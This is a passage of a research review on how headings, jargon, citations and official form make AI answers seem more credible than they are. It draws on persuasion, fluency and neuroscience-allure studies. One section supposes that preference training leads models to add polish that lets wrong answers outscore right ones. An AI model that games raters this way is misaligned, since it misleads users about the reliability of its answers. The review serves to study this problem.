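# How technical and official-looking formatting makes AI output seem more credible than it is

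## What counts as a formatting cue, and how credibility is measured

AI chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of it. They often answer factual questions in the style of an expert report, with headings, numbered points, technical terms, statistics and references. Readers have long taken these features as signs that a writer knows the subject and has done the work, but a language model can produce them in seconds whether or not its answer is right. Psychologists, interface researchers and machine-learning researchers have therefore studied whether presentation leads people to believe AI output more than they should, and how that affects their decisions. Their results are hard to compare without first defining what counts as presentation and as belief.

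### One claim in two forms

The following sentence is false:

> Old window panes are thicker at the bottom because glass slowly flows downwards.

Glass at room temperature flows far too slowly to change a pane's thickness over a few centuries. Old panes are uneven because early glassmaking methods left them that way, and glaziers often set the heavier edge at the bottom. Here is the same error as a technical report, with an invented reference number, an invented figure and an invented source:

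> **Technical Note GV-117/24: Gravitational Deformation of Historic Glazing**
>
> **1. Findings**
>
> 1.1 Soda-lime silicate glass exhibits viscous creep at ambient temperature.
>
> 1.2 Gravitational flow accounts for basal thickening in 87% of historic panes. Source: Hartmann and Lowe (2011).
>
> **2. Conclusion**
>
> 2.1 The thickness gradient in historic glazing reflects long-term downward flow.

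The report version adds a document number, a formal title, two headings, three numbered statements, technical terms ("viscous creep", "basal thickening"), a percentage and a citation, and it is more than three times as long. Each addition is a formatting cue, a feature of a text's presentation that a reader may take as a sign of quality. If the report form makes someone more confident in the false claim that glass flows, that is credibility inflation, a rise in belief that comes from presentation when the content is unchanged and does not justify it.

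The cues fall into five groups, and every one of them can carry real information in the right hands.

| Group | In the glass example | What a genuine one can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Viscous creep", "ambient temperature" | Precision, where an everyday word would be ambiguous |
| Layout | Headings, numbered statements | A structure that makes parts easy to find and compare |
| Evidence markers | 87%, the citation; in other texts, an equation | Something to check |
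| Official form | Document number, "Technical Note" | An institution that answers for the contents |
| Length | 45 words instead of 13 | Conditions, steps and exceptions |

Evidence markers, such as statistics and citations, are hard to classify as formatting cues. The headings and the document number add nothing about glass, but "87%" and "Hartmann and Lowe" add claims that somebody surveyed old panes and that a publication reports the result. A reader who becomes more confident on seeing them is responding to apparent evidence, which is reasonable if the evidence exists. An experiment that adds fake statistics to one version of a text therefore changes the content as well as the form, and its result does not directly apply to headings or bold type. A citation works purely as a formatting cue when the reader gives it weight without opening the source.

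Readers may judge AI answers better when they can open the cited sources. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper on an interface that links claims in AI answers to their evidence, summarises work by Kim and colleagues. In that work, explanations tended to increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

Official-looking formatting makes text seem more credible because people make assumptions about a kind of source before they examine anything it has published. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources language models favour, calls this "presumed credibility", a term it takes from Fogg and Tseng. An AI answer formatted like a technical note gains some of this credibility without the institution or reviewers behind a real one.

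Readers can also interpret the same cue differently. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how people judge research summaries, some participants who did not know who had written a text took its logical flow as a sign of credibility. They disagreed about technical language, which some saw as a mark of authenticity and others as a barrier. The counts are small, six for structure and twelve for technical language, so these findings are only suggestive.

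The weight a cue deserves depends on its cue validity, which is how much more often it appears in reliable texts than in unreliable ones. A reader who sees one document at a time has little chance to learn a cue's validity.

### What the studies measure

A researcher could ask people which of the two versions they prefer, but many might pick the glass report because it looks thorough, without believing any of it. (Such choices matter in AI development because companies use them to train preference models, which score answers in place of a human judge.) The researcher could instead ask how accurate or expert the text seems, which is perceived credibility, or how far people would depend on the system that wrote it, which is trust. Researchers usually measure both with rating scales. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the answer in one's own decision, and overreliance is doing so when the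 answer is wrong. Discrimination is how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones, so the glass report alone isn't enough to measure it, and a researcher would need a mixture of right and wrong answers.

People's trust in AI can differ sharply from their reliance on it. In the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI, citing its made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. The study attributes this to AI's constant availability and to the anonymity that lets students ask it questions without embarrassment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, describes other ways trust and reliance can differ. Someone may trust a system greatly mainly because it agrees with them, and someone else may have to use a system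 they distrust.

Trust scales are still useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, reports that scores on a three-item trust scale changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and that they predicted whether people intended to rely on it. But the review warns that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgment. Suppose a layout raises readers' estimate of a system's accuracy from 50% to 70%. If the system is right 90% of the time, their estimate is now closer to the truth, but if it is right 40% of the time, their estimate is further off. The trust rating is the same in both cases. A study that reports only that people trusted the formatted answers more therefore can't show whether the formatting did harm, because it leaves out how accurate the system was.

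Some measures of reliance can count agreement with an AI as overreliance even when the AI had no influence. If a reader already believes that glass flows, sees an AI answer that agrees, and keeps the belief, the advice may have changed nothing. But under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is overreliance because the final answer matches wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed measures based only on disagreements: how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer despite wrong advice. These measures require collecting an answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did. This procedure makes it possible to see how the advice affected people's answers, but it is fairly different from ordinary chatbot use, where people often ask because they have no answer yet.

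### Hit rate, false acceptance rate and threshold

Give readers a set of answers, some correct and some wrong, and let them accept or reject each one. The hit rate H is the share of correct answers they accept. The false acceptance rate F is the share of wrong answers they accept, which is overreliance in the form of a proportion. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, converts H and F into a measure of discrimination, d′, and a measure of general willingness to accept, the criterion c:

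d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Perception researchers use the same formulas to study how well people tell strong stimuli from weak ones, as in *Neural excitability and sensory input determine intensity perception*.

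The formulas assume that each answer seems more or less plausible to the reader, who accepts any answer above some threshold. Plausibility follows one bell curve for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. Correct answers seem more plausible on average, but the curves overlap. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. When d′ is zero, the reader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks is c, which is negative when the reader leans towards accepting answers and positive when the reader leans towards rejecting them. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies the same distinction to false news, which people may believe because they cannot tell it from true news or because they tend to believe most of what they read.

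An invented example shows what the split can reveal. Readers see 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in plain form, and accept 70 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones. Similar readers see the same answers as official-looking reports, and accept 80 of the correct ones and 52 of the wrong ones.

| Form | H | F | d′ | c | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.14 | 64% (70 of 110) |
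| Report | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.79 | −0.45 | 61% (80 of 132) |

Discrimination hardly changed, but the threshold did. Readers accepted ten more correct answers and twelve more wrong ones, so a slightly smaller share of the accepted answers was correct. The formulas cannot be used to tell whether the report form made every answer seem more plausible or made readers less demanding, because both would change H and F in the same way.

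Whether these readers are worse off depends on how often the system is right. If half of 200 answers are correct, good decisions (accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones) fall from 130 to 128. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and the acceptance rates stay the same, good decisions rise from 690 to 768, because most of the additional answers readers accept are correct. But readers also accept 52 wrong answers instead of 40, and if one of those is a drug dose, it could do serious harm even though decisions are better on average.

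The example also assumes that right and wrong answers are formatted the same way. If only the correct answers were formatted as reports, H would be 0.80, F would stay at 0.40, and d′ would rise to about 1.09. If only the wrong answers were, d′ would drop to about 0.47. In this example, whether readers who respond to formatting become better or worse judges depends on cue validity.

Sample size limits what much of the literature can show. An experiment with 100 answers of each kind estimates d′ only to within about ±0.36, even if every judgment is independent, so a small study that finds "no change in discrimination" may have missed a substantial change.

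Real readers often behave differently from the invented ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted a person's own first judgment, people adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. With H at 0.34 and F at 0.20, d′ is about 0.43 and c is about +0.63. These people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and reluctant to change their minds. Since the AI was right 77% of the time overall, Berger and colleagues conclude that people took too little of its advice. The advice consisted of bare verdicts and probabilities, so the data don't cover report formatting, but they do show that making people more willing to accept AI advice isn't always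 harmful.

When people rate their confidence instead of accepting or rejecting answers, researchers often replace d′ with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect discrimination. (The invented readers' d′ of 0.78 would correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.71.) *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 participants judged how likely it was that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants reached an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about correctness that the explanations did not convey.

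Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Each participant saw some of the model's answers with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one, and some with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident but did not improve their AUC, which was if anything slightly lower with long explanations (0.54) than with the bare statement (0.57). These results show the same pattern as the invented example, except that participants gave probabilities, so the study measured belief and not reliance.

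The same experiments also measured calibration, which is separate from discrimination. A person is well calibrated if, among the answers they rate as 70% likely to be right, about 70% are right. Someone who gives 70% to every answer from a system that is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. On multiple-choice questions, participants were badly calibrated and overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. Some of this overconfidence may come from the study design, because the researchers chose questions spread across the models' confidence levels. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered only 55% and 50% of these questions correctly, and a participant could reasonably have expected a chatbot to do better. AUC is less affected by this problem because it compares correct answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each.

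### Two routes to persuasion

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) distinguishes a central route, on which people weigh the arguments in a message, from a peripheral route, on which a simple cue such as an expert source persuades them. The routes are ends of a continuum, and which one dominates depends on the reader's motivation and ability. A reader who cares a great deal but lacks the knowledge to assess the arguments may have to fall back on cues. People who consult an AI system about an unfamiliar medical or legal question are often in that position.

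Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, developed over the same years, makes a similar division and also explains when people stop thinking. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, describe heuristics as learned rules of thumb, such as "experts know best" and "argument length equals argument strength". In this model, people prefer such rules to careful analysis (the least effort principle) and put in more effort only while their confidence is below the level they want for the judgment (the sufficiency principle). This suggests that, besides causing misplaced belief, formatting can stop readers from checking, if a reference number and a tidy structure make them confident enough. Processing fluency, the feeling that a text is easy to read, might have the same effect.

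The classic test is by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. Students heard strong or weak arguments for requiring all undergraduates to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate, attributed to either a national commission on higher education or a local high school. Students who believed the rule would take effect in ten years, too late to affect them, judged it mostly by its source, while those who expected it within a year judged it by the arguments.

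Wood, Kallgren and Preisler tested a cue closer to formatting, the length of a message, in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1985). They gave 120 students a transcript of a graduate student arguing against environmental preservation. Each argument came in a long version of about 160 words or a short one of about 80, with essentially the same information, and pretest readers had rated the two as similarly strong. The long version was more persuasive only for students who could recall few facts and experiences of their own about the topic. With strong arguments, those students' opposition to preservation on a 15-point scale was 4.9 after the long version and 3.6 after the short one. For students who could recall a lot, it was 4.0 and 3.9.

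The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. Groups had between 8 and 14 people, and the interaction between length and knowledge that the theory predicts was not statistically significant. Length did not detectably change how valid students rated the message, but it moved the opinions of the less knowledgeable ones and made the speaker seem slightly more expert. A study that measured only the perceived quality of the text would therefore have missed the effect.

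Critics doubt that cues and arguments are different things. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, proposed a "unimodel" in which one process handles both. Earlier research gives the critics some support. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), the number of arguments, six or two, was treated as message content, and highly involved readers responded to it, yet Chaiken and Ledgerwood list the number of arguments among the easily noticed cues. Petty and Cacioppo can accommodate this, since a single feature in their model can serve as an argument, as a cue, or as a reason to think harder. But this flexibility means that almost any result fits the model unless the experimenter measures the thinking directly.

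Reimer, Hertwig and Sipek (2012), in *Probabilistic Persuasion*, object to treating the use of cues as irrational. They point out that two-route research has no independent standard for what makes an argument good, only other people's ratings, so it cannot rule out that people attend to cues because the cues are more useful than the arguments. A reader who cannot assess "viscous creep" and relies on the look of a referenced technical note is following a rule that works as long as most such notes are right.

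## Three views of what polished presentation does to readers

Researchers disagree about whether readers who rely on formatting cues are making a mistake, and about what is to blame when those readers believe something false. One view is that presentation misleads readers, who assume that text that looks expert is expert. Another is that readers are mostly reasonable, because text that is well organized and easy to read has tended to be accurate and carefully written. A third view blames training methods that reward AI models for looking thorough. The three views are compatible, and some of the researchers below have given arguments for more than one.

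### Presentation misleads

One view is that readers who can't judge an answer's content judge it by how it looks. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines interact usually can't check the pharmacology, but can see at once that the answer has headings, technical terms and references.

Psychologists who study explanation have long warned that a satisfying explanation may be inaccurate. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists several features people prefer in explanations, including greater length, more causes, and even an empty label for the thing being explained. The best-known case is the seductive allure effect, in which people without advanced training rate explanations of psychological findings more highly if they include irrelevant neuroscience. Such material can lend an argument "an air of authority", according to *Replicating the ‘seductive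 allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*.

One proposed mechanism is processing fluency. People are more likely to accept a statement as true when it is easy to process, and Schwarz (2023) argues that this happens even when the ease comes from something unrelated to the statement's content. In one experiment, participants judged claims such as "Osorno is in Chile" true more often when the text contrasted strongly with the screen's background.

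Fluency cannot explain the appeal of jargon, though, because "viscous creep" is harder to read than "slow flow". Sperber argues in *The Guru Effect* that obscure intellectuals owe their reputation to readers who often assume that what they don't understand is profound, because they already trust the author. Something like this must explain the appeal of difficult text. So the view that presentation misleads relies on one mechanism for easy text and another for difficult text. This makes it as flexible as Petty and Cacioppo's model, unless its proponents say in advance which mechanism will apply.

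Researchers in human-computer interaction are more concerned with what people do when an AI system's explanation goes over their heads. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search. The explainer knows N_R concepts, including the one to be explained, and the listener already knows N_K of them. The explainer tries one concept after another until it finds a shared one, from which it can build a path to the new idea. If every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

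E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

With 100 concepts and 4 shared ones, the search takes 20 attempts on average, and with 9 shared ones it takes 10. Every attempt takes time, and every failure suggests that the listener and explainer have less in common than the listener hoped. A sensible listener may therefore give up before the explainer reaches a shared concept, even if both are honest and want to succeed. The listener must then either take the answer on trust or do without it. Truong and colleagues consider this especially risky with language models, which can produce compelling but spurious explanations, and they suggest that people who accept a few of these may ask for fewer explanations later. But the search model includes only honest explainers, so the warning about spurious explanations goes beyond its result.

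The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues give the view some support, since longer explanations raised people's confidence but not their discrimination.

### Readers are mostly reasonable

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, accept that fluency affects belief but deny that this is an error. They take their standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a mental process that produces true beliefs often enough. They set "often enough" at better than chance, and use Bayes' theorem to find out when fluency meets the standard:

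p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true) p(true) / [p(fluent | true) p(true) + p(fluent | false) p(false)]

They consider only statements that a person has met before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. The fluency terms cancel, leaving p(true | fluent) = p(true). A fluent statement is therefore more likely to be true than false as long as most statements a person meets are true. In their illustration, 90% of familiar statements are true and people judge 60% of these statements true, about the rate in an experiment with 71 students. People are then right in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases.

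The cancellation also limits the defence. If true and false statements are equally fluent, fluency does not help to tell them apart, and a person who believed every familiar statement would be right 90% of the time. The calculation justifies believing most of what one hears, but not favouring the fluent parts. Reber and Unkelbach think true statements are more fluent in practice, and regard equal fluency as a cautious assumption. The pyramid of Cheops, for example, has one true height and endless false ones, so the true figure should come up more often. True statements also fit together, and people find coherent material easier to process.

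A later study, *Truth feels easy*, ran five experiments with 712 participants to test whether true statements feel easier to read than false ones. People found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, but the difference disappeared when they did not know whether a statement was true. The ease reflected what they already believed, so it does not help someone judge a chatbot's answers about an unfamiliar subject.

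Reber and Unkelbach are more cautious about formatting than their general conclusion suggests. A new statement can feel fluent because its structure resembles that of earlier ones, but they say this kind of similarity is difficult to connect with truth. An AI answer formatted as a technical note is an example. They also name marketing and political campaigns as exceptions, since people may deliberately repeat false claims in them.

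Their best evidence that readers are reasonable may be that the habit can change. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, trained participants on statements whose truth they already knew. For one group, all the easily readable statements were false and all the faint ones true. These participants then believed unfamiliar statements more often when they were hard to read. The reversal also extended to repetition, so they believed repeated statements less often than new ones. People seem to learn from their surroundings what fluency indicates, and to revise it when the surroundings change. But chatbot users, unlike Unkelbach's participants during training, often never find out whether an answer was right.

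*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives a separate argument for the reasonable reader. It argues that people can reasonably trust what others tell them because they monitor the speakers, and it compares conversation to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also keep track of where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody behaves oddly.

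Listeners direct part of this vigilance at content, which takes little effort because it uses beliefs they already need to understand the message. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor and a friend says Gil is 22. Understanding the remark reminds you that medical training takes many years, so you have to doubt either your friend or your belief about Gil. Listeners direct the rest at the source, judging whether the speaker is competent and means well. Judging this separately for every topic takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form very quickly. In one study that Sperber and colleagues cite, ratings of how trustworthy a face looked after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. A reader could plausibly form an impression of a document's competence from its layout just as fast.

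The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made an older, opposing claim that people believe a statement automatically and reject it only afterwards, if they have attention to spare. In Gilbert's experiments, participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to be vigilant. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic belief disappeared. If Sperber and colleagues are right, formatting should influence readers most when they don't much care about the answer.

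Structure can also help readers stay vigilant. Sperber and colleagues argue that reasoning developed so that speakers could convince wary listeners and listeners could evaluate the arguments. Words such as "if" and "but" show how a claim is meant to follow from others, which lets readers check whether it does. A numbered derivation or a list of assumptions could do the same for an AI answer, if the reader knows enough to check the steps.

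Some researchers doubt that superficial features have much influence. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, re-examined two widely cited studies and found little support for the claim that brain images persuade people unduly. They point out that a brain image can carry real information, which is a legitimate reason to be persuaded. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports an experiment in which decorative pictures had no effect on whether people judged simulated posts to be true, and people relied entirely on whether the source was an expert. This result is less reassuring for official-looking AI output, because a document number and a formal title imitate an expert source.

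Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, apply similar reasoning to generative AI and conclude that fears about more and better misinformation are overblown. A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute explains that producers of misinformation may not want higher quality, since it can make a message look less authentic. The paper is about misinformation in the news and on social media, where many people pay it no attention, whereas someone who has asked a chatbot a question is waiting for the reply.

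The vigilance theorists concede that vigilance has limits. Hugo Mercier, a co-author of both papers, has also written a book against the idea that people are gullible. In an article on the book, Harkness (2020) reports Mercier's point that intuitions about trust evolved for face-to-face life and cope less well with counterintuitive science from strangers. Sperber and colleagues call vigilance "short-sighted" where information spreads through a whole population, and say that institutions have to make up for this. Medical boards and universities test and certify people's competence, and penalise those who falsely claim a certificate. An AI answer can look official without having been through any of these checks.

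### Models learn what raters reward

Sperber argued, in a reply to a critic of the theory, that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. In language model training, the listeners are the people who compare the model's answers. If they notice a tidy layout but miss a subtle error, they will reward the layout. Those who fault the training process think this happens routinely, and that it makes little sense to blame readers for responding to cues that developers have, in effect, selected for their appeal.

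The argument depends on how companies turn comparisons into training. A rater sees two answers and picks the better one. The company then fits a preference model to many such choices, usually on the assumption that the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

In an invented example, raters choose the more polished of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time, which makes polish worth about 0.20 points. The subject is hard to check, so when a right answer and a subtly wrong one have the same format, raters choose the right one only 54% of the time, which makes correctness worth about 0.16 points. If the two bonuses are additive, a polished wrong answer scores higher than a plain right one.

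An answer that is both accurate and polished scores highest, so polish need not replace accuracy. But a model can add headings to any answer, even when it can't work out the right one. Training on these scores would therefore push both right and wrong answers towards polish, and raters' slight preference for polish could make nearly every answer polished. The same could happen if another language model does the judging, or if developers compete on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes.

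None of this requires an intention to deceive. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that making AI systems useful may give them features that get past people's vigilance. This matters only if real raters and judges favour polish strongly enough, which is an empirical question.

### What happens when polish becomes cheap

Maynard describes the fluency and helpfulness of language models as "honest non-signals". The features are genuine, but they don't convey what they would in a person, because they take people much effort to produce and a model almost none. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can change for a reader.

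Suppose 60% of texts are reliable, and that polish appears on 80% of the reliable ones and 30% of the unreliable ones. AI then puts polish on 95% of the reliable and 90% of the unreliable ones, while the share of reliable texts stays the same. Out of 1,000 texts:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and polished | 480 | 570 |
| Unreliable and polished | 120 | 360 |
| Reliable and plain | 120 | 30 |
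| Unreliable and plain | 280 | 40 |
| Polished texts that are reliable | 80% | 61% |
| Plain texts that are reliable | 30% | 43% |

A reader who learned from the old texts gives a polished text an 80% chance of being reliable. That used to be right, but is now 19 points too high. The same reader underrates plain texts by 13 points, though few plain texts are left. The reader's average estimate rises from 60% to about 77%, although the texts are no more reliable than before. A reader who accepts whatever is polished would become worse at telling reliable texts from unreliable ones, with d′ falling from about 1.37 to 0.36.

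The odds form of Bayes' theorem separates the effect of polish from how common reliable texts are. The odds that a polished text is reliable equal the odds for texts in general multiplied by the ratio of the polish rate among reliable texts to the rate among unreliable ones. Before AI, polish multiplied the odds by 80/30 ≈ 2.7, raising them from 1.5 to 4, or a probability of 80%. With AI, it multiplies them by only 95/90 ≈ 1.06, raising them to about 1.58, or 61%.

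But the overall share of reliable texts could also change. If AI raised it from 60% to 79%, a polished text would again be reliable about 80% of the time. Readers who trusted polished texts as much as before would then have the right level of confidence, even though polish would barely help them tell reliable texts from unreliable ones. Reber and Unkelbach's defence also relies on most statements being true, not on fluency distinguishing the true ones.

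The calculation assumes that the reader can judge the text only by its polish. Anyone who knows the subject or opens a source has better evidence.

### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on five points, each of which researchers can test.

1. Whether formatting cues raise belief at all. Those who think presentation misleads expect a rise even when the content is identical, while Farah and Hook's criticism suggests that some apparent effects are responses to information.

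2. Whether the cues raise belief in wrong content. If belief rose only for correct answers, formatting would be helping. The vigilance theory predicts that readers resist a polished error when it contradicts something they know or when the answer matters to them. On the opposing view they often accept it, because they lack the knowledge to notice a contradiction.

3. Whether models learn the cues from what raters reward. They might instead be imitating the expert writing in their training text, or giving users a structure that really is useful. Comparing models before and after preference training would help, as would giving preference models counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ as far as possible only in one cue.

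4. Whether polish still carries information. The invented figures of 95% and 90% stand for quantities that researchers can measure, and the answer may differ between medical advice, computer code and scientific papers.

5. Which remedies work. If readers are too easily impressed, warnings and training might help them. If they are reasonable but have out-of-date expectations, they need feedback and sources they can check. If the fault lies in training, developers have to change what they reward. An early result is discouraging for warnings. In two experiments with 1,223 participants, a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. A warning about AI beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly weaken the article's influence, according to *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation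 With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*. Correcting the article's content afterwards did weaken it, and only the warning and the correction together removed it completely.

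## Do technical terms, mathematics and official language make a claim more believable?

Psychologists were testing whether scientific-sounding text impresses readers long before chatbots became common. Most of their experiments compare readers' ratings of a human-written text with and without something technical added. Adding a mention of the brain, an equation or a quote from a scientist often raises ratings, but using harder words for the same content has no clear effect or makes the author look worse.

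### Irrelevant neuroscience

Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues ran the original experiments on the seductive allure effect in 2008. They used 18 psychological findings, each with four explanations. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who knows less. The bad one merely restated that people misjudge what others know. The other two versions added that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain why people make the mistake because it only gives a location in the brain.

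*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* describes a study in which 81 novices, 22 students from a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts rated how satisfying explanations were, from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred good explanations to circular ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of the circular explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of these, and it lowered their ratings of the good explanations. The students responded to the irrelevant neuroscience more strongly than the novices did, despite having taken a neuroscience class.

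The versions with neuroscience were also longer, so participants might have preferred long explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins tested this and two other possibilities in three experiments in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015). (Their abstract gives 322, 255 and 159 participants, but their methods section gives 381, 260 and 170.) For the first experiment, they wrote short and long versions of each explanation, with and without neuroscience, using empty psychological wording as padding.

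| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Good or circular | 0.58 and −0.13 | 0.71 |
| With or without neuroscience | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Long or short | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.22 |

Length and neuroscience each raised an explanation's ratings independently, so length does not account for the whole effect of neuroscience. Each affected ratings about a third as much as the explanation's quality did.

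In the second experiment, participants saw a good and a circular explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or called them equal. They picked the good explanation in 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the circular one did. Even the lowest figure is well above the 33% expected from random choice among three options. The drop from 63.5% to 51.7% came mainly from undergraduates and was not significant among online workers.

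This resembles the invented example of official-looking reports, in which formatting made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart when only the wrong ones had it. The experiment had no pairs in which only the good explanation mentioned the brain, so it cannot show how much the cue would help in that case.

In 84% of the written justifications that referred to the brain, participants treated its mention as a merit. One wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff", though another complained of "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

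In their third experiment, Weisberg and colleagues compared explanations that referred to the brain in plain terms, such as "brain scans" and "visual area", with explanations that used technical ones, such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Both kinds were rated about 0.29 on average, against −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience, so the jargon had no detectable effect. But with about 85 people per version rating four explanations each, the margin of error on the difference between the plain and technical versions is roughly ±0.3 points or more, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

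If the vocabulary isn't responsible, the appeal may come from what the neuroscience seems to explain. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports an experiment in six sciences by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor. They added irrelevant material from the next more fundamental science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation, and ratings rose across the sciences. The increase was somewhat larger when they added neuroscience to psychology. Explaining a thing by its parts is often good science, so readers may be applying a sensible rule to texts that only look like such explanations.

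A follow-up supports this reading. The researchers asked 82 people which methods would help to investigate various phenomena, without showing them any explanations. People mostly chose methods from the field itself or from the next more fundamental field. The researchers consider these choices fairly well calibrated, though people somewhat overvalued neuroscience.

### How large the effect is

*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants, excluding people with expertise in a relevant field. On average, adding neuroscience to a text raised its rating by 0.25 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). If ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of a text with neuroscience would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of one without it about 57%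 of the time, compared with 50% if neuroscience had no effect.

The experiments' results varied a good deal. The true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.22 and 0.72 (the prediction interval). Bennett and McLaughlin removed eight outliers, which lowered the average effect to 0.20, and then looked for the source of the variation.

| Experiments | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
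| Each participant saw versions with and without neuroscience | 0.28 |
| Each participant saw only one kind of version | 0.18 |
| Of the latter, those measuring satisfaction, quality or felt understanding | 0.28 |
| Of the latter, those measuring convincingness or agreement | 0.09 |

An effect of 0.09 is very small, equivalent to about 53% instead of 57% in the comparison above. People can apparently find an explanation more satisfying without becoming much more convinced by it. Bennett and McLaughlin cite an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience strongly increased people's sense that they understood a study, by 0.94 standard deviations. It modestly raised their ratings of the study's quality, but did not make the study more convincing or change people's ability to find a flaw in it. A false sense of understanding could still affect whether someone checks an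 answer, even if their belief in it hardly changes.

Effects on mock jury decisions were also weaker than effects on satisfaction, and they varied widely. But trials are a poor test of presentation because the neuroscience in them is often relevant. Evidence of a brain abnormality can make a violent defendant seem both less blameworthy and more likely to reoffend, so it can support either a shorter or a longer sentence.

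The averages warrant caution. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed the difference between satisfaction and convincingness only after looking at the data, so this difference needs a planned test. They also found signs of publication bias. Small experiments that found no effect seem to be missing from the literature, and only one of the four unpublished studies they located had a significant result. The true average may therefore be below 0.25.

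Personal traits predicted very little about susceptibility. People who scored well on tests of reflective thinking or who enjoy effortful thought were about as susceptible as others. Expertise in the subject did protect people, but scientists from other fields still showed the effect.

Readers' existing opinions may matter too. In a study by Scurich and Shniderman, neuroscience improved ratings only when the conclusions agreed with what participants already believed. The vigilance theory predicts something like this. However, Weisberg and colleagues point out that the study had no comparison without neuroscience, so it is hard to say how much the neuroscience contributed.

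### A replication with more people

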